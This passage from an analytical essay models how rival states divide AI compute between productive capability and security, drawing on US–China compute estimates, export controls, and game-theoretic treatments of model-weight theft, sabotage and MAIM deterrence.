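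*Achieving Generational Peace in Mali through Intergenerational Mean-Field-Type Game-based Incentives* (2026) studies risk preferences in a model of armed groups. In its war equilibrium, groups with fewer resources invest less in arms, and groups with very few resources invest either none or all of them in arms. The first finding contradicts the basic model, in which both sides make equal efforts, but it need not contradict the paradox, because a smaller arsenal can still take up a larger share of a poor group's resources. The second is harder to reconcile with the corner solution above, because it allows a very weak state to invest nothing in security.

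The objection most relevant to states comes from *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019), which models groups whose members fight among themselves while the group as a whole fights an outsider. The paradox holds for the internal conflict but not for the external one, and rivalry between two countries is external. Laboratory experiments have given the paradox some support, but the players were individuals.

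### How much compute the United States and China have

Estimates of national compute differ in what they count. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate based on customs records. It puts 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The gap may be widening, since the American share of new compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures relayed by Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*.

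The gap is wider when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70%. These figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips was smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of world compute and a third of China's total. Adding that 3% to the 5% brings China's ownership share close to the customs-based figure.

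The ownership figures also omit computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both smuggled and rented chips and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation, based on the needs of Chinese AI models, gave roughly the same number, but ChinaTalk is confident only in the order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, later estimated 4.6 million for 2026 and 8.8 million for 2027, as ServerNews reports in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute puts the American lead in training compute at about 16 to 1. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own data on China as a lower bound because so little is public about the country's computing infrastructure.

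### American export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it replaced its presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and similar processors with case-by-case review. The conditions for export include testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments at half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits, according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

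By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the transfer of 879,868 H200 and comparable AMD chips to firms with links to China, according to a congressional committee's count reported in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh (*Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*). But Beijing has limited H200 imports to encourage the use of domestic processors, and around 600,000 of the approved chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these licensed chips to China.

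The day before, the Commerce Department had issued a rule on rented compute. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the centre will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Remote access could make up a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, so the rule could matter more than the halt in shipments.

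### Applying the model to these figures

At 7 to 1, the basic model with m = 1 places China well past the limit and predicts that it puts all its compute into security. This is plainly wrong, because Chinese companies train and sell AI models. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The model allows China some capability compute at that ratio only if m is below about 0.32 or, with m = 1, if the contestable share is below about 0.49.

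The same threshold determines whether tighter controls would raise or lower American output in the model. If m is 1 and each country could take or deny more than half of what the other produces with AI, every further tightening raises American output. If the contestable share is smaller, each tightening lowers it slightly. Using the 16 to 1 estimate for training compute instead reduces the threshold to about 0.24. Nobody has measured the contestable share, so the compute figures alone are not enough to determine which case applies.

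These figures also may not measure R, the compute a state can direct, because private companies own most American compute. A Chinese firm that rents chips in Malaysia can train a model on them, but Beijing would be unwise to rely on them for defence, since an American rule or the chips' owner could cut off access. The rule on remote access therefore probably removes mostly capability compute. The model also holds both stocks fixed, while Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new global computing capacity is doubling every nine months.

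Compute is also an imperfect guide to a state's AI capability. The Institute for Progress estimates that leading Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind American ones despite the 16 to 1 gap in training compute, and it attributes this partly to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. The theoretical model assumes that each unit of capability compute produces one unit of output, so it would have predicted a much larger difference.

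Advocates of export controls often have goals other than output. Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026) that America and its allies must stay ahead because authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to repress their citizens and alter the balance of power. The model's payoffs include neither harm, and a government that gives them enough weight could reasonably accept the loss of output. The model is more useful for judging the narrower view that weakening a rival always makes the stronger state richer. That view is false whenever the rival still produces something the stronger state has a claim on. The model also omits revenue from chip sales.

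## What if greater capability itself makes a state more secure?

In the models so far, a unit of compute either produces output or protects the state, never both. General-purpose AI fits this assumption poorly, because an AI system that checks software for a country's companies can also find flaws in the government's networks, or in a rival's. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes the boundary between specialised military AI and general-purpose AI as increasingly blurred.

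With this kind of overlap, the same chip-hour does both jobs. This differs from moving a chip from one job to another, which the equation R = k + g already allows.

### Protection as a by-product

Let σ be the protection that a unit of capability compute gives while it does its ordinary work, as a fraction of what a unit of security compute would give. Then

Security strength = g + σk

This strength replaces g in the ratio formula, while the two states keep equal stocks and all output stays open to dispute. The extension is illustrative, as are the numbers throughout. Moving a unit of compute from capability to security now adds only 1 − σ to a state's strength, because the unit was already giving some protection. At the best split,

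m(1 − σ)k = g + σk

and since g = R − k, the capability share is

k/R = 1 / ((1 − σ)(1 + m))

or 100% if the formula gives more than that. For two states with 100 units each and m = 1:

| σ | Security share | By-product protection | Total strength | Output each state ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 37.5% | 12.5 | 50 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 17% | 33 | 50 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50 | 50 | 100 |

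Total strength is 50 in every row. The states want as much strength as before, but they need less dedicated compute to get it. Security compute falls to zero once σ reaches m/(1 + m), the security share in the basic model. That threshold is a third if m is 0.5 and two-thirds if m is 2. If m is 1 and a rival can reach only a fifth of a state's output, the threshold is only 0.1.

None of the works discussed here estimates σ, and it probably varies by task. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that battlefield equipment needs durability and reliability more than speed, so converting civilian chips for it is likely to be inefficient. Intelligence analysis and military research can use ordinary chips, which suggests a higher σ for those tasks.

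Greater capability could even make a state less secure, which would make σ negative. Hickey discusses Jacquelyn Schneider's capability–vulnerability paradox, in which a new military technology makes a state depend on resources that its enemies can attack. More capable models are also more worth stealing. At σ = −0.2 and m = 1, the security share rises to 58% because each state must offset the exposure its capability creates.

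### Rivalry without a security budget

When the security share is zero, the states may still be competing through capability. In the last row of the table, each state has 50 units of strength and would lose output to its rival if it let its capability fall.

When capability itself provides security, extra compute is worth more to its owner. In the basic model with m = 1, one more unit of compute raises its owner's payoff by a quarter of a unit, but if both states rely entirely on by-product protection, it raises the payoff by a full unit. In a more decisive contest, with m = 2 and σ at two-thirds or above, an extra unit adds one unit to joint output and 1.5 to its owner's payoff, with the additional half unit coming from the rival. Each government would therefore give up as much as 1.5 units of output for compute that produces one. If both did so, their shares would stay the same and each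 would have given up more output than it gained. An inspector looking for arms would miss this competition, because it would consist only of data centres running commercial models.

Slowing down also lowers a state's payoff. In the same example, a state that leaves 40 of its 100 units idle loses 58 units of payoff if its rival changes nothing, and the rival gains 18.

Overlap also weakens the paradox of power. With m = 1, the states with 120 and 80 units of compute received equal incomes when there was no overlap. At σ = 0.5, the leader has no security compute, while the weaker state puts 19 of its 80 units into security. The weaker state would seem more aggressive to someone comparing security shares, even though the leader has 60 units of strength and its rival about 50. Once σ reaches 0.6, neither state has any security compute and each receives exactly what it produces.

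### When capability multiplies dedicated effort

The additive formula implies that general AI can protect a state that has no dedicated defences at all. That is plausible for a coding assistant that helps every company write software with fewer flaws. A better model for detecting intrusions, on the other hand, does nothing for a network that nobody monitors. An alternative formula covers this second case:

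Security strength = g × k^β

Here β measures how strongly capability raises the value of dedicated effort. Moving a unit into security increases g but makes all the existing security compute slightly less effective. For equal rivals, the balance of gain and loss gives

g/R = m / (1 + m + mβ)

With m and β both at 1, each state puts a third of its compute into security and ends with 67 units of output. The share falls to 20% if β is 3, but it never reaches zero, because a state with no security compute has no strength, however capable its AI is. As m grows without limit, the share rises toward a ceiling of 1/(1 + β), which is 50% when β is 1. In the basic model, it approaches 100%.

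Overlap lowers the security share under both formulas, but only one allows it to fall to zero. Most states probably have some protection of each kind. If so, a very capable state could stop allocating compute to routine defence and still keep a cyber command.

### The security dilemma

The states in these models arm partly because they want each other's output. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that states might arm even if they all wanted only to keep what they have, because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. For example, the navy that Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid other states' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer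 Britain, while no British naval victory would threaten Berlin. Jervis notes that the British often overlooked the threat their navy already posed to Germany's colonies and trade.

When capability also makes a state more secure, a state can set off this dilemma without arming. Suppose two states have 100 units of compute each, with m = 1 and σ = 0.5, so neither puts any into security. State 1 then adds 50 units for its hospitals and banks. Its strength rises from 50 to 75, which would reduce state 2's share of joint output from 50% to 40% if state 2 did nothing. State 2's best reply is to move 24 units into security, which leaves state 1 with 124 units of output instead of the 150 it might have expected. State 2 is responding both to its smaller share and to the larger output it can now claim. We can't separate these motives, fear and greed, in the algebra, and state 1's government would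 also find it hard to tell them apart.

According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. States that can survive being cheated have time to wait for clear evidence of a threat. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would be catastrophic. A similar judgement would affect how much compute a state moves into security when its rival opens a large data centre.

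### The offence–defence balance

Jervis argues that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and also when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

Scholars have defined this advantage, the offence–defence balance, in several ways, including the ease of taking territory and the cost of an attacking force relative to the force needed to stop it. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, define it broadly to include technology, doctrine, geography and anything else that helps an attacker or a defender, except the quantity of arms. In their model, two equal states divide their resources between arms and other uses and decide whether to attack, and a war eliminates the loser.

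If defence has a large enough advantage, peace is the only equilibrium. As attack gets easier, the states need more arms to deter each other, as in the earlier model of separate attack and defence. If offence has a large enough advantage, however, war is the only equilibrium, and any further advantage to the attacker reduces arming. This is because extra arms improve a state's chance of winning most when attackers and defenders have equal odds. Once attackers have better odds, being the attacker matters more than having a slightly larger force. The earlier model doesn't produce this reversal because it has no reward for striking first and never eliminates a state.

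Bressler and colleagues conclude that states are worst off when offence has an intermediate advantage and best off when defence has a strong one. They advise caution because leaders have often overestimated the advantage of attacking, as Austria-Hungary did when it invaded Serbia in 1914. Their model covers arms but not productive compute. If its logic carries over to compute, a fall in the share spent on security could mean either that defence has become easy or that attack has become so easy that extra security no longer helps.

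It is uncertain whether AI will shift the balance towards offence or defence. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which looks at harm to society more than war between states, calls the overall balance unclear and often contentious. The balance may also depend on how much is invested. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that the effect of greater investment varied widely across military scenarios and probably favoured offence in the case of missiles. The paper adds that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a somewhat weaker model. For a threat like that, σ would be close to zero even for a state with a large lead.

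### When attackers' AI wears down defences

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono 2026) models a contest in which an attacker tries to break into a defender's computer systems and each side buys AI at a constant price. The paper wasn't written about states, and its model can't predict what share of compute a side would devote to security, because neither side has a fixed stock of compute or a productive use for it. But the model does show how the protection AI provides can depend on what the other side does.

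The chance of a breach is

q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)·d·s)]

where a and d are the attacker's and defender's investments in AI, and q₀ is the chance of a breach when neither has invested. The attacker's AI has two effects. It makes attacks more potent, which raises h(a), and it makes each unit of defence less effective, which lowers δ(a). The last term, s, measures how broad the defender's warning signals are.

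Suppose q₀ is 20%, δ and s start at 1, and the defender invests 4 units. The chance of a breach falls to 4.8%. If the attacker then invests one unit and makes its attacks 40% more potent, the chance rises to 6.5%. If that unit also halves the effectiveness of the defence, the chance rises to 10.4%.

Bono's arms-race ratio compares how much a small extra investment by the attacker raises the chance of a breach with how much the same investment by the defender lowers it:

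Ratio = h′(a)(1 + δ(a)·d·s) / (h(a)·δ(a)·s) + |δ′(a)|·d / δ(a)

The primes mark rates of change. The first term comes from stronger attacks, and the second, the erosion premium, comes from wearing down the defence. Before either side has invested, the ratio is α/(δ₀s), where α and δ₀ are the initial values of h′ and δ. If α is 0.5 and δ₀s is 1, the ratio is 0.5, so an extra unit of defence achieves twice as much as an extra unit of attack. Once the defender has invested 4 units, the ratio rises to 6.5 if the attacker's first investments reduce δ at a rate of 1. An extra unit of attack then achieves 6.5 times as much as an extra unit of defence, partly because there is more defence to wear down. The defender is still much safer than before, since the chance of a breach is only 4.8%.

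According to Bono, there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest if √(h/δ) is strictly concave in a, meaning that each further unit of the attacker's AI raises it by less than the last. This holds if the gains in potency diminish (h″ < 0) and erosion satisfies δδ″ ≥ 2(δ′)², a condition that exponential erosion fails. If the equilibrium is unique and the best responses are bounded, the two sides reach it by gradual adjustment from any starting point.

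The proof of uniqueness has a gap, however. It substitutes the defender's best response into the attacker's payoff and then maximises, which gives the best choice for an attacker that moves first and anticipates the response. In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker instead takes the defender's investment as given. The conditions may still be sufficient, but the proof doesn't establish that they are.

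The paper's main result concerns a defender with N attack surfaces, the separate places where an attacker might get in. Let γ be the degree to which a warning on one surface helps detection on the others. If the defender has a fixed capacity to process warnings and must spread it over all the surfaces, the ratio before either side invests is

αN / (δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1)))

With 100 surfaces and the numbers above, the ratio is 50 if the defender shares no warnings between surfaces, 4.6 if γ is 0.1, and 0.5 if γ is 1. Full sharing removes N from the formula, so adding surfaces no longer shifts the ratio in the attacker's favour. Having many surfaces is still risky, because if each of 100 surfaces independently has a 1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 63%.

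Bono's erosion effect is a reason to doubt that σ stays constant for states dividing compute. If σ fell from 0.5 to 0.2 as both rivals' AI improved, the security share at m = 1 would rise from zero to 37.5%. The result on shared warnings also suggests that two states with the same security share could have very different levels of protection. Bono argues, without a formal derivation, that separate defenders tend to buy too much private protection and share too few warnings, and allied governments could well make the same mistake.

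### Can observers tell the two uses apart?

A rival, or a researcher measuring the security share, has to work out what a state's compute is for. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) defines distinguishability as how easily a technology's military uses can be told from its civilian ones. This depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. The paper separates distinguishability from integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

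Their study covers 24 weapons technologies, some of which became easier or harder to distinguish over time. In 1962 American intelligence could locate the main Soviet space-launch facilities but struggled to tell the space programme from the missile programme, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 it could tell them apart easily. The Soviet Union had put its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to the rockets and how the Soviets deployed them, rather than to better spy satellites.

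They place cyber weapons, modern drones and space technology since 1970 in a "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and inspections would expose too many other secrets. Based on their theory, they expect military AI to belong there too. But AI is not one of their 24 cases, and their rules for choosing cases exclude components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons.

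*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the stronger claim that civilian and military AI research are "completely inseparable". It contrasts AI with nuclear technology, where reactors use low-enriched uranium and weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. But Vaynman and Volpe class civilian and military uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, because the same plant can make material for either.

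Hickey, who works at OpenAI, rates distinguishability separately for each stage of AI development: very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for compute and high for military hardware. Satellites and sensors might detect a large training run from its heat, power use and water use, but they wouldn't show what the model was for. Because fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset) takes little compute, a state could also adapt a civilian model for military use after observers had classified it. Hickey says it is hard to define whether a data centre is offensive or defensive, so observers first have to settle whether its use is military or civilian. This graded view is more convincing than the claim that military and civilian AI are completely inseparable, because a missile guidance computer and a hospital's chatbot are easy to tell apart even if both began with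 the same research.

Partial visibility lets observers estimate a state's security share only as a range. Suppose they can identify 10% of its compute as security and 60% as capability, but cannot classify the remaining 30%. The security share is then between 10% and 40%. In the basic model with m = 1 and 100 units each, a rival's best reply is 35 units of security compute if the true figure is 10%, and 49 if it is 40%. A rival that assumes the worst therefore puts more compute into security, even if the unclassified compute is entirely civilian.

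Even with perfect labels, σ would remain unknown. With m = 1, the model predicts a security share of 10% if a rival can reach only a fifth of a state's output and capability gives no protection. It predicts the same share if a rival can reach all of the output and σ is 0.44. One way to distinguish these cases would be to compare how often attackers break into similar networks that have equal security budgets but different access to general-purpose AI.

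## How do theft and sabotage change the split?

In the guns-and-butter model, whatever one state takes, the other loses. By contrast, a state whose AI model is stolen keeps the original and loses only its lead. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for months, but a rival that copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training.

### A leakage model

Suppose a state puts g of its R units of compute into protecting its models and the rest into capability. A rival puts h units into theft, and a fraction h/(h + g) of the state's capability leaks to it. The state values its own capability minus its rival's. The capability that the rival builds for itself doesn't depend on g, so we can leave it out for now. The state then chooses g to maximise its net lead:

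(R − g) − (R − g) × h/(h + g) = (R − g) × g/(h + g)

Another unit of security compute costs the state a unit of capability but reduces the fraction that leaks. The two effects balance when g² + 2hg = hR, which gives

g = −h + √(h² + hR)

This model and its numbers are illustrative. If R is 100 and h is 12.5, the state puts 25 units into security and 75 into capability. A third of its capability leaks, so the rival gains 25 units and the state's net lead is 50.

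| Rival's theft effort (h) | Security compute (g) | Fraction that leaks | Net lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 82 |
| 5 | 18 | 22% | 64 |
| 12.5 | 25 | 33% | 50 |
| 50 | 37 | 58% | 27 |

A rival that uses just one unit of compute on theft reduces the state's lead by 18 units, half through leakage and half because the state diverts compute to security to limit the leakage. But however hard the rival tries, the state never puts more than half of its compute into security, because beyond that point it would have too little left to protect.

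Unlike in the basic guns-and-butter model, a state with more compute can devote a smaller share of it to security. If the state's compute doubles to 200 units while the rival's theft effort stays at 12.5, the security share falls from 25% to about 20%. It stays at 25% if the theft effort doubles too.

### How much a state minds being copied

The state in this model minds a unit of capability in its rival's hands as much as it values a unit in its own. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* allows for other attitudes by multiplying the rival's capability by a rivalry coefficient, ψ. The paper doesn't apply this payoff to theft, but it fits the leakage model. The best level of security compute becomes

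g = −h + √(ψh(R + h))

or zero if the formula gives less than that. With R at 100 and h at 12.5, the state puts 25 units into security if ψ is 1, but only 14 if ψ is 0.5. At or below about 0.11, it puts in nothing and lets its rival copy everything. A government that wanted AI only for its own hospitals and factories would lose nothing in this model if another country copied its models, so it would have no reason to guard them.

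The reason for security therefore differs from the reason for arming in guns-and-butter. There, a state arms to keep or win output, even if it doesn't care how well its rival does. Here, theft raises the two states' combined capability. In the example with h = 12.5, 75 units of capability compute give the owner 75 units of capability and the rival another 25. Two states that wanted to maximise joint output would share their AI models freely.

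### When the rival chooses how much to steal

So far, h has been a fixed number, but a rival decides how much to steal by comparing theft with building its own models. Suppose it also cares only about the gap between the two states. It keeps adding to its theft effort until the last unit brings in exactly one unit of stolen capability, which happens at

h = √(g(R − g)) − g

With R = 100, the two states' choices are consistent with each other at g = 27.6 and h = 17.1, where about 38% of the state's capability leaks.

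If the rival has 60 units of compute of its own and there is no theft, the state has 100 units of capability to the rival's 60, a lead of 40. With theft, the state has 72.4 units. The rival builds 42.9 and steals 27.6, for a total of 70.6, so the lead shrinks to less than two units. The state still does better by accepting some theft than by preventing all of it, because full prevention would take 50 units of security and leave it with 50 units of capability to the rival's 60.

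These figures probably exaggerate what a thief gains, because the model adds stolen capability to what the thief already has. A stolen AI model that can do the same things as the thief's own adds little. The thief also needs chips to run what it steals. A state with a tenth of its victim's chips could copy the best AI model in the world and still serve only about a tenth as many users, so chip restrictions can limit the damage from theft even though they can't prevent it. Theft can also be all-or-nothing, in which case the fraction that leaks is better read as the chance that the thief gets the file, and the averages stay the same.

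### A defender that moves first

In the game just described, the state gains nothing by moving first. Each side's gain is the other's loss, so the state's best choice is the same whether or not the rival sees it in advance. Order matters more when defender and attacker value different things, as in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026). In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other responds after seeing it. The defender in this paper is the operator of an AI system, not a state, and it spends money on protection instead of drawing on a fixed stock of compute.

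The defender first chooses two rates. One is the rate f at which it finds flaws in its own system, using automated tests or human testers. The other is the rate p at which it repairs the system after a break-in. The attacker sees both and decides how much effort, a, to put into searching for a flaw, at a cost of c per unit. Each unit of effort adds r to the rate at which it finds one. If the defender finds the flaw first, the opportunity is gone. If the attacker does, it gains v for every unit of time until the repair. The attacker's expected payoff is

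(v/p) × ra/(ra + f) − ca

The first small amount of effort brings in vr/(fp) per unit and costs c. The attacker therefore stays away if

f × p ≥ vr/c

The effects of the two kinds of defence multiply. In the paper's numerical example, v is 4 and r and c are both 1, so the product of the two defence rates has to reach 4 to deter the attacker. When both rates are at their starting value of 1, the attacker searches and succeeds in breaking in half the time. If the defender doubles both rates, the product reaches 4 and the attacker gives up.

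Deterring the attacker is not always worth the money. In the same example, the defender loses 8 for every unit of time that the system is compromised, so spending nothing costs it 4 on average. If raising f by one costs 1.5 and raising p by one costs 2, full deterrence costs 3.43. The defender's best choice is to spend about 1.40, mostly on repair, and accept a one-in-three chance of a break-in, for a total expected cost of 3.03. Majumdar and Chavan solved the model for 25,921 combinations of the two costs. Deterrence was the best choice only if faster discovery cost no more than 1 or faster repair no more than 0.25. They did not calibrate any of these values to real attacks.

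This result needs adjusting for stolen weights, because fixing the vulnerability stops the next theft but the thief keeps the model. It makes more sense here to read p as the rate at which a stolen model goes out of date. With p at 1, the defender has to raise f to 4. If stolen models stay useful for twice as long, p is 0.5 and f has to reach 8. A better incident-response team doesn't raise p, but a state can raise it by improving its own models quickly, so fast progress also protects against theft.

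The paper also gives conditions under which testing and repair are enough to close every hole. The defender needs a lasting chance of finding each remaining flaw, repairs that work, and updates that don't undo earlier repairs. If there are 1,000 flaws and the defender has at least a 1% chance of finding each one in any round of testing, it can be 95% sure of having fixed them all after 991 rounds. Repairs that cover whole families of flaws make this much faster. If each round turns up one of the 1,000 at random, fixing them singly takes about 7,500 rounds on average, but only 72 if they belong to 20 equal families and one repair fixes a whole family. The number of possible attacks keeps growing for a state whose models gain new tools and longer memories every few months. Such a state eventually stops each particular attack, but there may never be a time when it has stopped them all.

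### Sabotage

Sabotage destroys capability instead of copying it. Suppose the rival puts its 12.5 units into sabotage and destroys the fraction h/(h + g) of what the state builds. The state keeps (R − g) × g/(h + g), the same expression as its net lead in the leakage model, so it again puts 25 units into security. Its lead is again 50, but here the state loses 25 units, whereas in the leakage model the rival gains 25.

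However, the motive for preventing sabotage is broader. A state that cares nothing about its rival's capability would ignore theft in the leakage model, but it would still put 25 units into preventing sabotage, because sabotage destroys its own capability.

The saboteur's motive is narrower, since it gets nothing it can use. Suppose two states each grow by 10 if neither interferes with the other. Sabotage costs the saboteur 1 and its victim 4. A state that cared only about its own growth would never pay that cost. If each state's payoff is its own growth minus half its rival's, the game looks like this:

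| | B: refrains | B: sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A: refrains** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1.5, B gets 6 |
| **A: sabotages** | A gets 6, B gets 1.5 | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 |

Each state does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and each grows by 5 instead of 10. In general, sabotage is worthwhile when ψ times the damage is greater than the saboteur's own loss, which in this example means when ψ is above 0.25.

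These payoffs are invented, but the game has the structure that Root describes for the United States and China. In the single-round version, economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. The competition gets worse with each feature Root then adds: "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike.

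The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because the threat of later punishment often helps rivals cooperate. One possible explanation is that an early lead in AI could settle the contest, leaving the loser no later round in which to retaliate. Root finds that cooperation is possible only when the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as the misuse of AI or its spread to others.

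### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the possibility of sabotage should keep states from starting any bid for dominance that they expect their rivals to wreck. They argue that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and that the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

The threat's effectiveness depends partly on how likely the sabotage is to succeed. Suppose a bid for dominance uses 30 units of compute and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If a rival is certain to attack the bid and has a probability q of stopping it, the bid is worthwhile when 100(1 − q) is more than 30. Deterrence therefore requires sabotage to succeed at least 70% of the time. The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. If it would lose 80 from the other state's dominance, an attack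 with a 70% chance of success prevents an average loss of 56. The rival will hold back if it expects to lose more than that from retaliation, and a state that knows this can make its bid anyway.

Critics doubt that either condition holds. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published by RAND, assesses the proposal. A later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls MAIM useful and thought-provoking but concludes that its basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither country could strike the other in the way it requires without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strongest against threats to stop a large project permanently. The threat of a covert cyberattack that spoils a few weeks of training is much more credible, but a state that expects only a few weeks' delay has little reason to give up its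 bid.

Rivals also have to be able to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI project. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that advanced AI is developed in commercial clouds, where it is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, and warns that states may act on rumours of a breakthrough. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and a rival's intelligence service flags 90% of real bids and 10% of ordinary projects. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be real bids. A state that attacked every flagged project would mostly hit ordinary ones, and the victims would learn that restraint doesn't protect them.

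A threat can change the split even if nobody carries it out. In the earlier example, a state with 100 units of compute faces 12.5 units of theft. If its rival treats anything above 60 units of capability compute as a bid for dominance, the state stops at 60 and puts the other 40 into security, since it can't safely use them for capability. Its security share rises from 25% to 40%, and its net lead falls only from 50 to 46. An observer might mistake the extra security compute for preparation for a conflict, when the state is staying below its rival's limit.

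*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand whatever happens on the way to advanced AI. It doesn't present this as a way to win the race or slow it down. In the sabotage game above, resilience could remove the dilemma. If spare data centres and backups cut the damage from 4 to less than 2, a state would lose more than it gained by sabotaging its rival. Even if those precautions reduced each state's growth by 1 unit, both would grow by 9 instead of 5.

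However, resilience and MAIM work against each other, because a state that can withstand sabotage can bid for dominance more safely. Which approach is better depends on why states would attack. Resilience helps both states if they routinely sabotage each other to slow each other down, but if they would attack only to stop a bid for dominance, resilience removes the deterrent against making one.

### What is known about weight theft

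The International AI Safety Report 2026 recorded no confirmed case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. This is limited evidence of safety, because the owner of a copied file still has the original and may never notice the theft, and a company or government that does notice may not disclose it. If there had been three thefts, each with an independent one-in-five chance of becoming public, there would be a 51% chance that none of them did.

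According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), operations less ambitious than stealing a model's weights could also erase a substantial part of a leader's lead. For example, an employee who describes a better training method in conversation may give away months of work. The paper also says that AI might help developers prevent cyberattacks reliably, and that the balance between attack and defence matters especially between states because their resources are relatively similar.

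Rivals can also obtain a capability without breaking into anything. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how long different groups take to obtain a capability that its developer is withholding. They might steal the weights, build a similar model themselves, train one on the original's outputs, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release. If the routes are independent and each has a constant rate of success, the rates add up. In the baseline, which uses assumed values, a sophisticated adversary succeeds at a rate of 0.95 a year, or after about 1.05 years on average. If theft made up 0.4 of that rate (also an illustrative figure), perfect protection of the weights would raise the average only to about 1.8 years.

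In the leakage model, ψ determines whether a state should protect its weights less when its rival has other ways to get the capability. Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of getting it by a route that security compute can't block. If ψ is 1, the state still puts 25 of its 100 units into security, because the other routes reduce the value of capability and the value of security in the same proportion. If ψ is 0.5, it cuts security compute from 14 units to about 10.5, because it still values the capability even when its rival has it too.

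Keeping a model secret can also delay people who would use it for defense. In Commey's baseline, ordinary defenders, such as the many separate groups that maintain software, need about 1.4 years to find a substitute for a restricted model, longer than the sophisticated adversary needs. A state that restricts its best model could therefore delay its own hospitals and software companies more than it delays its rival. The leakage model omits this delay because the only downside of protection it counts is the compute used.

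## What changes when chip prices, trade and growth respond to the split?

The models so far give each state a stock of compute and let it divide that stock once. No published general-equilibrium model appears to determine chip prices, trade and later stocks of compute together with each rival state's split. Clancy and Naugle connect many of the parts of such a model for two nations, but without equations. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) has equations for an economy with compute and labour, but it doesn't include rival states. For now, we have to rely on models that each let one more variable respond.

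### When arming shrinks the prize

Suppose that each state keeps everything it produces and competes only for a prize of fixed value V, such as a disputed territory. In equilibrium each puts mV/4 units of compute into security, however much it has, as long as it has that many. With m = 1 and a prize worth 200, that is 50 units. The basic guns-and-butter model, where the prize is the output left after arming, also gives 50 units for two states with 100 each. The results differ once the states grow:
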